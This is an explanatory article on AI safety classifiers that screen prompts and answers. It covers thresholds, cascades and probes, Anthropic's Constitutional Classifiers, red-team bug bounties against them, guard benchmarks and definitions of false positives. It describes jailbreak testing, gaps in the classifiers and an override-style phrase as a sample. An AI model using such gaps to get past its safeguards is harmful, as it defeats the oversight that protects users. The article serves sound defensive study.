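# Screening prompts with safety classifiers: false-positive budgets and the cost of blocking attacks that would have failed

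## What a prompt filter is and where it sits

A prompt filter is a classifier that reads what people send to an AI service and judges whether it breaks the service's rules. It is separate from the language model that writes the answers. Many services run a similar classifier over the answers before the user sees them. Either kind is called a guard model, or guard, and the language model it protects is called the main model. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, defines the guard's job narrowly as reading a piece of content, deciding whether it is safe and, if it isn't, naming the policy it breaks.

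Operators add guards because training alone has not made any model reliably safe to open to the public. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, but people keep finding ways to phrase prompts so that the model helps anyway. These prompts are called jailbreaks, and a guard gives the service another chance to stop them. The guard will also stop some harmless requests, and some harmful ones that the main model would have declined on its own. A legitimate user loses an answer when the guard stops a harmless request, but it is harder to see what anyone loses when it stops an attack that would have failed.

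### One request, start to finish

Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out language models, can filter both prompts and answers. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the input filter checks a prompt against every policy the customer has configured, running the checks in parallel to save time. If a check trips, the user gets a message that the customer wrote in advance, and AWS discards the model's inference. Otherwise, the main model writes an answer and the output filter checks it. The output filter then passes the answer on unchanged, replaces it with a prepared message, or masks parts of it, such as personal data. The customer pays for the input check but not for the main model when the input filter blocks a prompt. If the output filter blocks the answer, the customer pays for both checks and the answer.

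The main model sits between the two filters and can refuse a request itself, a behavior it learned in training. A refusal is usually ordinary text, and an output filter lets it through if it finds nothing harmful in it. The guard, which is outside the main model, imposes a block regardless of what the model would have done.

Users and software can easily confuse classifier blocks with model refusals. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, tell developers that the two are distinct but that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, returns both with the stop reason "refusal". Another field normally names the classifier that fired, but Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that this field is empty when the stop fits no named category. A count of "refusals" in such a log therefore combines classifier blocks with model refusals.

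Services differ in what they screen and when. Artificial Analysis notes that some products screen only the prompt and others only the answer. A single guard can also check both in one call. An input check can run alongside the main model, while an output check may have to hold text back until the guard has checked it. Anthropic's classifiers sometimes stop an answer after the user has received part of it.

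The content a guard reviews matters as much as when it reviews it. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* requires that the main model's answer be left out when Llama Guard, a family of guards that anyone can download, classifies the user's input. An input filter of this kind therefore has to classify a request without any information about how the main model would respond. The input may also include much more than the user typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 review everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results. A user can therefore trigger the guard with a document that someone else wrote.

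### From a score to a consequence

A guard's verdict usually starts as a number. Llama Guard 3 writes "safe" or "unsafe", and Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* explains how to turn that into a score by treating the probability of the verdict's first token (a word or piece of a word) as the probability of "unsafe". The operator picks a threshold, and the guard flags any prompt that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful prompts but also flags more harmless ones.

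Some guards, such as WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, return only a yes or no instead of a score. The software wrapper that Mozilla.ai documents in *WildGuard* treats a missing verdict on the request as a flag, so a harmless prompt can fail the check because of a formatting error.

Cloud platforms usually present the threshold as a setting with a friendlier name. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, written for the classic version of its Foundry portal, describes four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high) and a default that filters anything rated medium or above. AWS uses "filter strength", which is easy to misread because high strength means a low threshold. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* prints a sample record that lists confidence, filter strength, detection and action separately. The guard's confidence that the text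 was violent was low, but the filter strength was high, so the text counted as detected. The action was "none" because the customer had asked for no action. If the customer had chosen to block detected content, the same text with the same score would have been blocked.

So a flag is not yet a block, and operators do quite different things with one.

They can stop the request outright, as in the Bedrock example, or use a fallback, which means sending it to a less capable model. Anthropic uses a fallback for most flags on Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, but not for prompts that try to extract the model's internal reasoning. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes similar rerouting, with a notice that shows which model answered. In other cases, OpenAI tells the user that the request needs more safety checks, which can take extra time, and offers a retry on a faster model that may handle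 complex requests less well.

A flag can also trigger further screening. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade in which lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more compute. In the version in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first stage is a low-compute probe that reads the main model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Because a flag at this stage leads only to a closer check, the system can tolerate many more false alarms from the probe than from a guard whose flags end conversations.

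The operator can instead record the flag without acting on it. AWS calls this detect mode and recommends it for testing a guard before it affects customers. Microsoft offers an "annotate only" setting, but customers need Microsoft's approval to use it for the main harm categories. Flags can also accumulate against an account. OpenAI monitors its API for signs of suspicious cybersecurity activity and, past certain thresholds, may temporarily limit a customer's access to the model while it reviews their activity.

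### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Each prompt is either harmful or harmless, and the guard either flags it or doesn't, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows how many of 10,000 prompts would have each outcome, assuming for illustration that 1 in 100 is harmful. It uses the error rates Meta published for Llama Guard 3 on English prompts. Llama Guard 3 is an older guard, but it has a complete set of figures.

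| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| Harmless | 564 | 9,336 | 9,900 |
| Total | 658 | 9,342 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags, here 94 of 100. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, here 564 of 9,900, or 5.7%. Some tests instead report specificity, the share of harmless prompts that get through, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, assumed here to be 1%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, here 94 of 658, or about 14%.

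That last figure is lower than the 95% precision Meta report for this guard at the same recall and false-positive rate, but both are correct. Meta's three published numbers are consistent only if a little over half of the prompts in their test were harmful, compared with 1% in the table. Precision depends on the share of harmful prompts because it is calculated down a column of the table, which combines harmful and harmless prompts, while recall and the false-positive rate each use a single row. At a base rate of 7%, roughly the share of toxic prompts that Artificial Analysis give for ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts from a public chatbot demonstration, the same guard would have a precision of about 55%.

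The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless prompts are in the test, so a rate quoted without its test set means very little. In Mozilla.ai's benchmark figures, *WildGuard*'s false-positive rate is 1.2% on XSTest, a hand-built set of safe prompts containing words that often appear in unsafe ones, and 79% on OR-Bench, another set of prompts chosen to provoke wrongful flags.

### Harm, form and topic

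This section has used "harmful" broadly so far, but guards differ in what they look for. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes three separate targets for Amazon's product: categories of harmful content such as violence and hate, a category named "Prompt Attack", and topics the customer chooses to deny.

A guard that looks for harmful requests classifies prompts by what the user wants. Llama Guard 3, for example, sorts harmful requests into 14 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to defamation. The typical mistake is to flag a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen process on a laptop, because of its vocabulary.

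A guard that looks for the form of a jailbreak checks whether the prompt's structure seems designed to get around the main model's training. Microsoft runs a separate yes-or-no classifier for this, on by default. It might flag a user who writes "ignore everything I said above and start the wedding toast again", because the wording resembles an attack even though the user only wants a toast. It can also miss a plainly worded harmful request, which has no suspicious form, but trained refusals should handle that sort of request best.

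A guard for restricted topics classifies a prompt only by its subject, which need not be dangerous. A bank might bar its chatbot from giving investment advice, and the guard might then block a customer who asks what "index fund" means on a statement. Anthropic's classifiers restrict certain work on competing AI models under the company's commercial terms. When a topic is dangerous, developers may deliberately make the restriction broad. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* states that the safeguards catch a large fraction of dual-use biology questions (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), including questions about drug design, and does not recommend the model for professional biology research. If that guard blocks a pharmacologist's legitimate question, it is working as its designers intended, so the number of false positives depends on whether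 such blocks are counted as errors.

### Who runs them

Model developers guard their own services. Anthropic lists safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of protection for Astra: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers and offline detection. Astra is the first model OpenAI has designated as reaching its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Cloud platforms such as AWS and Microsoft sell or bundle guards for the models they host, and let customers set much of the policy. On AWS's Bedrock, one account can have several guardrails, each configured for a different application.

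Other firms download an open guard model and run it themselves. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis, in partnership with NVIDIA, compared versions of the main families: Meta's Llama Guard 4, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, Google's ShieldGemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. They differ in training and in who writes the rules. Llama Guard comes with a fixed list of hazards, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard and Granite Guardian take a policy or criterion that the operator supplies with each request.

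### Two components that can stop the same request

Nearly all of these guards sit in front of a model that already refuses many requests. Published refusal rates are rare, but OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Suppose a perfect guard screened the same 1,000 prompts from that set for each model. It would flag all 1,000 both times. With Astra, about 915 of those blocks would change nothing, because the model would have refused anyway, and at most 85 would prevent harmful help. With GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 410 would prevent harmful help, almost five times as many, even though the guard's recall and other statistics would be the same. The figures of 85 and 410 are upper limits because a model can fail to refuse and still give an answer that is no use to an attacker.

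The operator also can't tell from the log which blocks were useful. When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops a request before any output, the returned record has an empty answer and an output count of zero. The operator can see that the classifier fired, but not what the main model would have written.

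## How the classifiers are built and how well they detect

The three main kinds of guard are language models trained to give a verdict, small text classifiers, and probes that read the main model's internal activations. A probe needs roughly 20,000 times less computation per token than even a fairly small language-model guard, so the design largely determines how much screening an operator can practically run on every prompt.

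### Three designs and what they cost

Developers build a language-model guard by fine-tuning an ordinary language model, which means training it further, on prompts labeled harmful or harmless. In use, software puts each prompt into a template that describes the task, and the guard then classifies it. The guard keeps much of the original model's ability to handle paraphrase, foreign languages and long documents. It also needs a lot of computation, about two arithmetic operations per token for each of the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training). By that rule, *Constitutional Classifiers++* puts a model with 4 billion parameters at about 8 billion operations per token.

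A small text classifier is usually an encoder, a network that reads a whole passage and assigns it a label but can't write text. Typical examples have 110 million to 270 million parameters, so they need 3% to 7% as much compute as the 4-billion-parameter guard. They are often trained for a narrow task, such as recognizing hate speech or rating politeness.

A linear probe uses the main model's activations instead of running a separate language model. For each token, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The probability of harm after token *t* is σ(w · a_t + b), where a_t is the list of activations, w and b are learned in training, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The main model computes the activations anyway, so this calculation is the only extra work.

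The table applies these rules to a prompt of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

| Component | Example | Operations for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, for comparison | 27 billion parameters | 54,000 billion |
| Language-model guard | 4 billion parameters | 8,000 billion |
| Small text classifier | 110 million parameters | 220 billion |
| Probe | reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model | 0.4 billion |

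A probe reads the main model's activations, which only the model's operator can access, so a company that uses a model through an API can't add its own probe. Developers also have to train a new probe for each main model.

Training a probe to judge text as it arrives is also awkward because the labels describe whole conversations. Two conversations can open identically before one turns harmful, and ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 50% throughout the shared opening, even though it is harmless. To fix this, Anthropic weights each token's share of the training error in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the probe's raw score averaged over 16 tokens and τ controls how strongly high scores dominate. Tokens with low scores count for almost nothing, while a high score in a harmless conversation brings a heavy penalty. The averaging keeps a single odd word from triggering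 the probe.

Anthropic's best probe performed nearly as well as a guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, on about 7,000 exchanges produced by human attackers. The developers set both to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, so guards with the same false-positive rate on everyday chat can have different rates on scientific requests.

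### Anthropic's first system, from rules to thresholds

Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a written list of rules, the "constitution", which names the kinds of content to restrict and to permit. In the version for chemical weapons, the restricted list includes acquiring controlled chemicals, and the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and common medications. The permitted list also includes plainly harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as how to make a fake ID. The classifiers learn to let those through, leaving them to the main model's refusals or another guard.

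The developers next turn the rules into training data. They use a language model with no refusal training to write requests that cover both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise mistrain the classifiers. The developers then create more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and inserting them into known jailbreaks, and they have a model invent further attacks. Finally, they add harmless text from outside contractors rather than from users' conversations. Because the process starts from written rules, the developers can change the policy by editing the rules and rerunning the process, without collecting new examples by hand.

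They train two classifiers on this material. The input filter works like other language-model guards. The output filter has to work while the user watches the answer appear, so after every token it uses the text so far to estimate whether the complete answer will be harmful. If this score crosses the threshold, the answer stops.

The developers first train the output filter on each token's own score, then gradually shift to the highest score so far, because a stop can't be undone. An answer that looks dangerous at token 50 ends there, even if it would have looked innocent by token 200. In a check on 10,000 answers to jailbreaks, the system blocked 96.7% of the attempts, but in 117 cases the part of the answer released before the stop was already harmful.

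In the last step, Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of the two thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while staying under fixed limits on wrongful flags.

### What the first system stopped

The automated test ran jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without the classifiers, to seek answers to ten chemical-weapons questions. The held-out set contained 5,681 attempts built from techniques that the developers had kept out of the data augmentation. The developers kept only prompts that had gotten harmful help from a model with no refusal training.

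Anthropic reports that 86% of the attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Of every 100 attempts, the main model stopped 14 without help and the classifiers stopped about 82 more, or 95% of those that would otherwise have succeeded. That percentage is much more informative than a count of everything the classifiers flagged.

In a second test in the same paper, Sharma and colleagues took a 10% sample of the prompts that human testers had sent to an earlier prototype and replayed them against several systems. Only 14% succeeded with no guard, and even a model with no refusal training gave harmful help on just 16%. The researchers suggest this is probably because the testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the guard. An input filter cut the success rate to 2%, and adding an output filter cut it to 0.5%. The unguarded success rate was therefore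 86% on one set of attacks and 14% on another, against two versions of the same main model, so the share of blocks that stopped an attack that would have succeeded must differ just as widely.

The human testing was a bug bounty that paid up to $15,000. Of the 405 people invited, an estimated 183 actively took part, spending between 3,200 and 7,400 hours in total. Their goal was a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten target questions. None of the 113 reports described one, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Nine reports described methods that got answers to more than six questions at that standard.

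Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In the paper's illustrative calculation, an attacker with the most successful tester's results would be about 100,000 times less likely to complete a 50-step process than someone with an unrestricted model. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, which isn't true of real laboratory work, so it is more useful for explaining the goal than for estimating risk.

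A bigger problem with the bounty result is that the prototype that withstood the testers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would make it useless as a product. The system with the low refusal rate came later, and those testers never tried to break it. In February 2025, The Decoder (2025) reported that someone had passed all eight levels of a public demonstration after about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours of collective effort. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by then, but Anthropic later acknowledged that one had turned up in a bug bounty.

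The practical version added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model. Sharma and colleagues estimated this from Anthropic's API prices and 1,000 sampled exchanges, which averaged about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens. Input therefore made up around 97% of the text the two filters processed, and much of it was presumably documents and earlier conversation. The overhead could be quite different for a service with short prompts.

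The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled at random from Claude.ai. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55 points. The rise was larger on chemistry questions. The researchers also tried instructing Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the guard, with and without worked examples. Every version was less robust, cost more and added more refusals than the fine-tuned classifiers.

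### The two-stage successor

In further testing, Anthropic found successful attacks that were hard to recognize without reading the prompt and the answer together. The company replaced its two filters with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer in light of the prompt. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* focuses mostly on reducing the compute, first with a cascade of two language models and then by using a probe as the cascade's first stage.

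The table gives the results for each version. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (earlier filters = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Queries stopped on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
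| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% overhead is a percentage of the computation used by the earlier filters, not by the main model. Anthropic estimates that the added computation is roughly 1% of the main model's.

#### Why a cascade is cheaper

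A cascade's average compute per exchange is c₁ + e × c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the compute each stage uses on one exchange and e is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. In the cascade of two language models, the first was about a third the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Setting c₂ at 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the compute needed to run the stronger model on everything. With a probe in front, c₁ falls to almost nothing and e is about 5.5%, so the total is about 0.055. That is about one-eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving Anthropic reports.

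The cascade of two language models cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from the cascade design. An updated second-stage model and a more efficient software pipeline would have cut the cost to a third on their own.

#### Why it also wrongly stops fewer people

The system blocks a harmless request only if both stages flag it. If the first stage flags 5% of harmless prompts and the second flags 1% of those, the system blocks 0.05% of harmless prompts, whereas the first stage alone would block an intolerable 5%. Running the second stage only on flagged prompts also saves money, so the operator can use a stronger classifier there than it could afford to run on all traffic.

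But recall multiplies in the same way, since an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the stages caught 99% and 95% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, the cascade would catch about 94%. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold in the cascade of two language models low enough to send the vast majority of the attacks in its internal test data to the second stage.

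In the final version, when the probe passes an exchange on to the language-model guard, the system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the guard's. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the guard make different mistakes. They agreed less about which attacks looked worst than two language-model guards did.

OpenAI also uses two tiers, but its first is a topic classifier that checks only whether the content relates to a subject such as biology. This kind of filter should rarely miss a plainly biological question, but it will also flag a lot of ordinary science for the second tier to clear.

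#### One month in the shadows

A shadow deployment runs a guard on real traffic and records what the guard would have done, without affecting any user. Anthropic ran the final system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Out of every million queries, the probe would have sent about 55,000 to the language model, and the system would have stopped about 500, or 0.05%.

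Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system flagged, including any real attacks. The false-positive rate for that month's traffic was therefore at most about 0.05%.

The summary also describes the result as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%, which overstates the improvement. The older figure is the increase in refusals per conversation beyond what the main model already refused, while the newer one counts all flags per query. The comparison in the table is fairer, though its rows come from different periods and main models. Separate input and output filters stopped 0.073% of real queries, and the final system stopped about a third fewer. It stopped slightly more than the cascade of two language models, and its main advantage over that cascade was that it used less compute.

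#### How strong the red-teaming evidence is

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, with bounties of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

One vulnerability is little evidence for ranking the systems. If the final system were as vulnerable as the separate filters, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a tester who finds a weakness will keep working on it. The trend across all four systems makes a real improvement likely, but there is too little data to tell how large it is.

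A universal jailbreak can exist even if a bounty program finds none. The bounty for the cascade of two language models also found none, but expert testers outside the program later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Independent tests of open guards

Outsiders, including the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies, have attacked versions of Anthropic's classifiers, but researchers can't download the classifiers and run them on their own test sets. Independent comparisons therefore cover open guard models and commercial products, and the figures look far worse than those for Anthropic's classifiers. Much of the difference comes from what the test sets contain.

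*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), from the AI company Domyn, is the largest of these comparisons, testing 14 guards on 79,331 pieces of text. A 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the best recall, catching 84% of the unsafe text. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25%, and Meta's 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 caught 33%.

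About 85% of that text comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence fragments from the web that an automated tool had scored for toxicity. These fragments aren't requests to a chatbot, and they include every safe item. Another 15% comes from BeaverTails, a set of human-labeled harmful examples. Only 257 items come from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two collections of harmful requests written to test language models.

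The next table splits the results by source. The share of safe text flagged follows from the published recall and precision. (The paper's charts of error counts imply higher shares for several guards, but they don't agree with its other scores.)

| Guard | Unsafe text caught | Safe text flagged | Web fragments caught | HarmBench caught | StrongREJECT caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 84% | 46% | 80% | 100% | 55% |
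| WildGuard, 7 billion | 74% | 33% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| EthicalEye, 0.27 billion | 60% | 36% | 71% | 7% | 23% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 33% | 11% | 22% | 92% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 25% | 7% | 20% | 81% | 83% |

Llama Guard 4 misses most of the web fragments but catches more than 90% of the harmful requests, which are closer to what a chatbot's guard is meant to screen. EthicalEye, a small text classifier, shows the opposite pattern. It catches 92% of profanity but only 19% of violent content, which suggests that it relies heavily on vocabulary.

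The labels are also unreliable. Harsh and colleagues count a web fragment as unsafe if its toxicity score exceeds 0.5. That score is an average over the fragment and the text that originally followed it, even though the benchmark tests only prompts. Raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 reduces the unsafe share of the whole benchmark from 91% to 24%. The ranking of the top guards hardly changes, but 84% recall on such material is weak evidence of how well the same guard detects requests for dangerous help.

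Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall, arguing that a miss is more dangerous than a wrongful flag. But a guard can raise its recall by flagging almost everything. PoliteGuard, a politeness classifier, flags 59% of unsafe text and about 54% of safe text, which is barely better than chance, yet it ranks three places above Llama Guard 4. Qwen3Guard's lead also depends on the benchmark counting its middle category, "controversial", as unsafe. Counting that category as safe lowers its recall from 84% to 47%, with about 7% of safe text flagged. That is still clearly better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which catches 25% at about the same rate of wrongful flags, but the gap is much smaller.

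Harsh and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between size and recall across 14 open guards. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones caught more jailbreaks at the same limit on false positives. These findings are compatible because the 14 guards also differ in their training data and policies. With so few guards, an effect of size could easily go unnoticed.

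Artificial Analysis used material closer to real chatbot traffic. Of its 7,232 prompts, 5,083 come from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest (a mix of synthetic and human-written prompts) and 450 from XSTest, including 250 safe prompts with alarming vocabulary. Its partner in the comparison, NVIDIA, has several of its own guards in the test. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it published the instructions it gave each guard so that others can check for favoritism. It also had to write a safety policy for guards that expect one, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, so their scores partly depend on how well it wrote the policy.

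Its headline score is F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), averaged over the three sets with equal weight. One XSTest prompt therefore counts about 11 times as much as one from ToxicChat. Like precision, F1 also depends on the base rate. With the error rates Meta published for Llama Guard 3, it would be about 0.94 if half the prompts were harmful, 0.70 at 7% and 0.25 at 1%. This average can help a buyer draw up a shortlist but can't predict how many flags will be wrong in deployment. Artificial Analysis recommends looking at recall and specificity separately and concludes that no single guard is best for every product.

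The third comparison is BELLS, from the French AI safety center CeSIA, which ran its main tests in January and February 2025. Its test set has 990 direct prompts, split equally between benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions of them. According to *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, specialized products did worse than general language models simply told to classify a prompt as harmful or benign. Two of the products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the direct prompts in some of the most dangerous categories. Some products flagged anything in the form of a jailbreak, including a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

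That comparison is partly unfair, because products such as Prompt Guard are built to recognize the form of an attack and not its subject. CeSIA argues that a deployed filter has to handle both. Its scoring is lenient on false positives, though. They make up half of the overall score but are measured only on direct prompts, so a guard loses no points for flagging every harmless request in a jailbreak's wording. The result doesn't conflict with Anthropic's finding that fine-tuned classifiers beat an instructed model. Anthropic fine-tuned a capable language model for one narrow subject, whereas BELLS tested general-purpose products, several of them built on much weaker models.

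A service that uses its main model to screen every prompt can come close to doubling its computing bill. But screening may help even if the guard is no smarter than the model it protects. CeSIA also checked whether models' responses matched their own classifications of prompts, and found a mismatch on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than half for Mistral Large. In some cases, the model refused a prompt it had classified as benign. In the others, it answered a request it had classified as harmful, and a second copy of the same model, used as an input filter, could have blocked that request.

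## What counts as a false positive

A false positive is a flag on a request that the guard should have let through, which can be judged in at least three ways. A flag is wrong by policy if the written rules allow the request. It is wrong by intent if it stops someone who meant no harm, even when the rules called for the flag. It is wrong by outcome if the request could not have led to harm, whoever sent it.

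Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses the term in two of these ways. It defines false positives as cases where "classifiers fire on out-of-scope content", which depends on what the policy covers. But it also applies the term to the biology questions that Fable 5 refused at launch, when the company was deliberately blocking almost all biology. Those flags followed the policy and count as false positives only because the people asking were legitimate.

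### Four hard cases

A nurse asks what dose of a sedative would kill an adult, and a classifier flags the question. In August 2026, Anthropic widened the clinical help that Fable 5 gives to health professionals, but toxicology requests still go to a less capable model. A question about a lethal dose could count as either clinical or toxicological. The flag is clearly a false positive if we judge it by who is asking, but if we judge it by the policy, that depends on where the rule writers drew the line between the two categories.

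The guard's only input is her words, and somebody planning a poisoning could type the same ones. Suppose 1,000 people send the same question and 999 of them are harmless. A guard that applies a fixed threshold to the text alone must flag all 1,000 or none, so its false-positive rate on that question is either 100% or zero. Better training can't fix this, though information about the sender could. Anthropic makes the same point about penetration testing and similar security work, where the legitimate and criminal versions differ mainly in who does the work and with what authorization. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block such work until the company can better limit access to people it trusts.

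Under Anthropic's cybersecurity policy, a flag can be correct even when the user's purpose is defensive. The policy has four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Suppose a developer finds a flaw in her own code and asks for help fixing it. This is benign use, so a flag would be a false positive by any test. If she then asks the model to look for other flaws in the program, the request is low-risk if widely available models could find them too and high-risk if they couldn't. If she next asks for code that exploits the original flaw, to check that her fix works, she is asking for exploit development, which is high-risk and which Anthropic intends to block. A flag on that request is correct under the policy, although her purpose hasn't changed.

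Suppose a classifier flags a novelist's request for help making a bombing in her thriller technically accurate. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a standard test set, includes easier versions of this case, such as a film director who asks how best to blow up a fake hospital. A small Mistral model running with a safety instruction refused to help him. The novelist's request is harder to judge because she wants real detail. Rules about weapons usually restrict such information whatever the purpose, and people also use fiction as a cover for harmful requests. The flag is a false positive if we judge it by who is asking, but it may not be if we judge it by the outcome. If the main model would have written working instructions, dangerous readers could find them in her book.

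Suppose someone asks in plain words for help making a nerve agent, and the classifier flags the request. The flag is correct according to the policy and the person's intent. But it is a false positive if we judge by outcome, because the main model always refuses this request, so it would have failed without the classifier.

| Flagged request | By policy | By person | By outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
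| Nurse asks about a lethal dose | Depends on the rules | Error | Error |
| Developer asks for a fix to a known flaw | Error | Error | Error |
| Developer asks for an exploit to test her fix | Correct | Error | Error |
| Novelist asks for accurate bomb-making detail | Correct | Error | Depends on the answer |
| Plain harmful request that the main model always refuses | Correct | Correct | Error |

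The usual false-positive rate covers only harmless prompts, so it leaves out errors like the one in the last row, where the nerve-agent request is harmful. Blocking that request is a redundant block, meaning a block on a harmful prompt that would have failed without the guard.

Redundant blocks can still greatly reduce the share of flags that are useful. In the earlier example with Llama Guard 3's error rates, the guard flagged 658 of 10,000 prompts, of which 94 were harmful. If the main model would have refused 80 of those 94, only 14 flags prevented anything. The share of useful flags would fall from 14% to about 2%, with no change in the false-positive rate. It is better to count redundant blocks separately from wrongful flags, because only wrongful flags deny legitimate users an answer.

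### The safety margin

Operators sometimes flag harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers deliberately set to trigger on "a set of requests that we know are likely benign". The company calls this band of requests a safety margin, and because of it a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

A guard's scores are imprecise, so some harmful requests score lower than they should. If the operator sets the threshold exactly where it wants to separate allowed requests from blocked ones, those low-scoring harmful requests get through. Setting the threshold lower creates a margin that can catch them.

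Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 3, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.5 misses 6.7% of harmful requests and flags 6.7% of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduces the share of harmful requests missed to 0.6% but raises the share of harmless requests flagged to 31%. Real scores won't follow such regular curves, especially when attackers try to lower theirs.

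The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks change the guard's output only slightly, so the attacker gets help with requests inside the margin but not with the seriously harmful ones beyond it. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier launch.

Whether a block inside the margin is an error depends on whether it is judged by the policy or by the person making the request. Low-risk dual use, which includes scanning publicly accessible systems and testing encryption protocols for research, largely overlaps with the margin. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but openly blocks a large fraction of them. Blocking a researcher who is testing an encryption protocol is therefore an error when judged by the person, but not when judged by the policy, since the published rules provide for such blocks.

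Blocks on benign requests such as debugging are harder to classify. Anthropic doesn't intend its classifiers to block these requests, but it describes the blocks that do happen as likely "false positives as part of the safety margin". Such a block contradicts the list of allowed uses, but it also results from a threshold that the company chose deliberately.

Broadening a policy can lower a false-positive rate judged only by that policy, even if no more legitimate requests get through. A rule against all biology would produce almost no false positives by this measure, however many students it blocked. The breadth of the rules also affects how much traffic they block. Sharma and colleagues report a rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic for classifiers with rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, well above the 0.38-point rise for the version that covered only chemical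 weapons.

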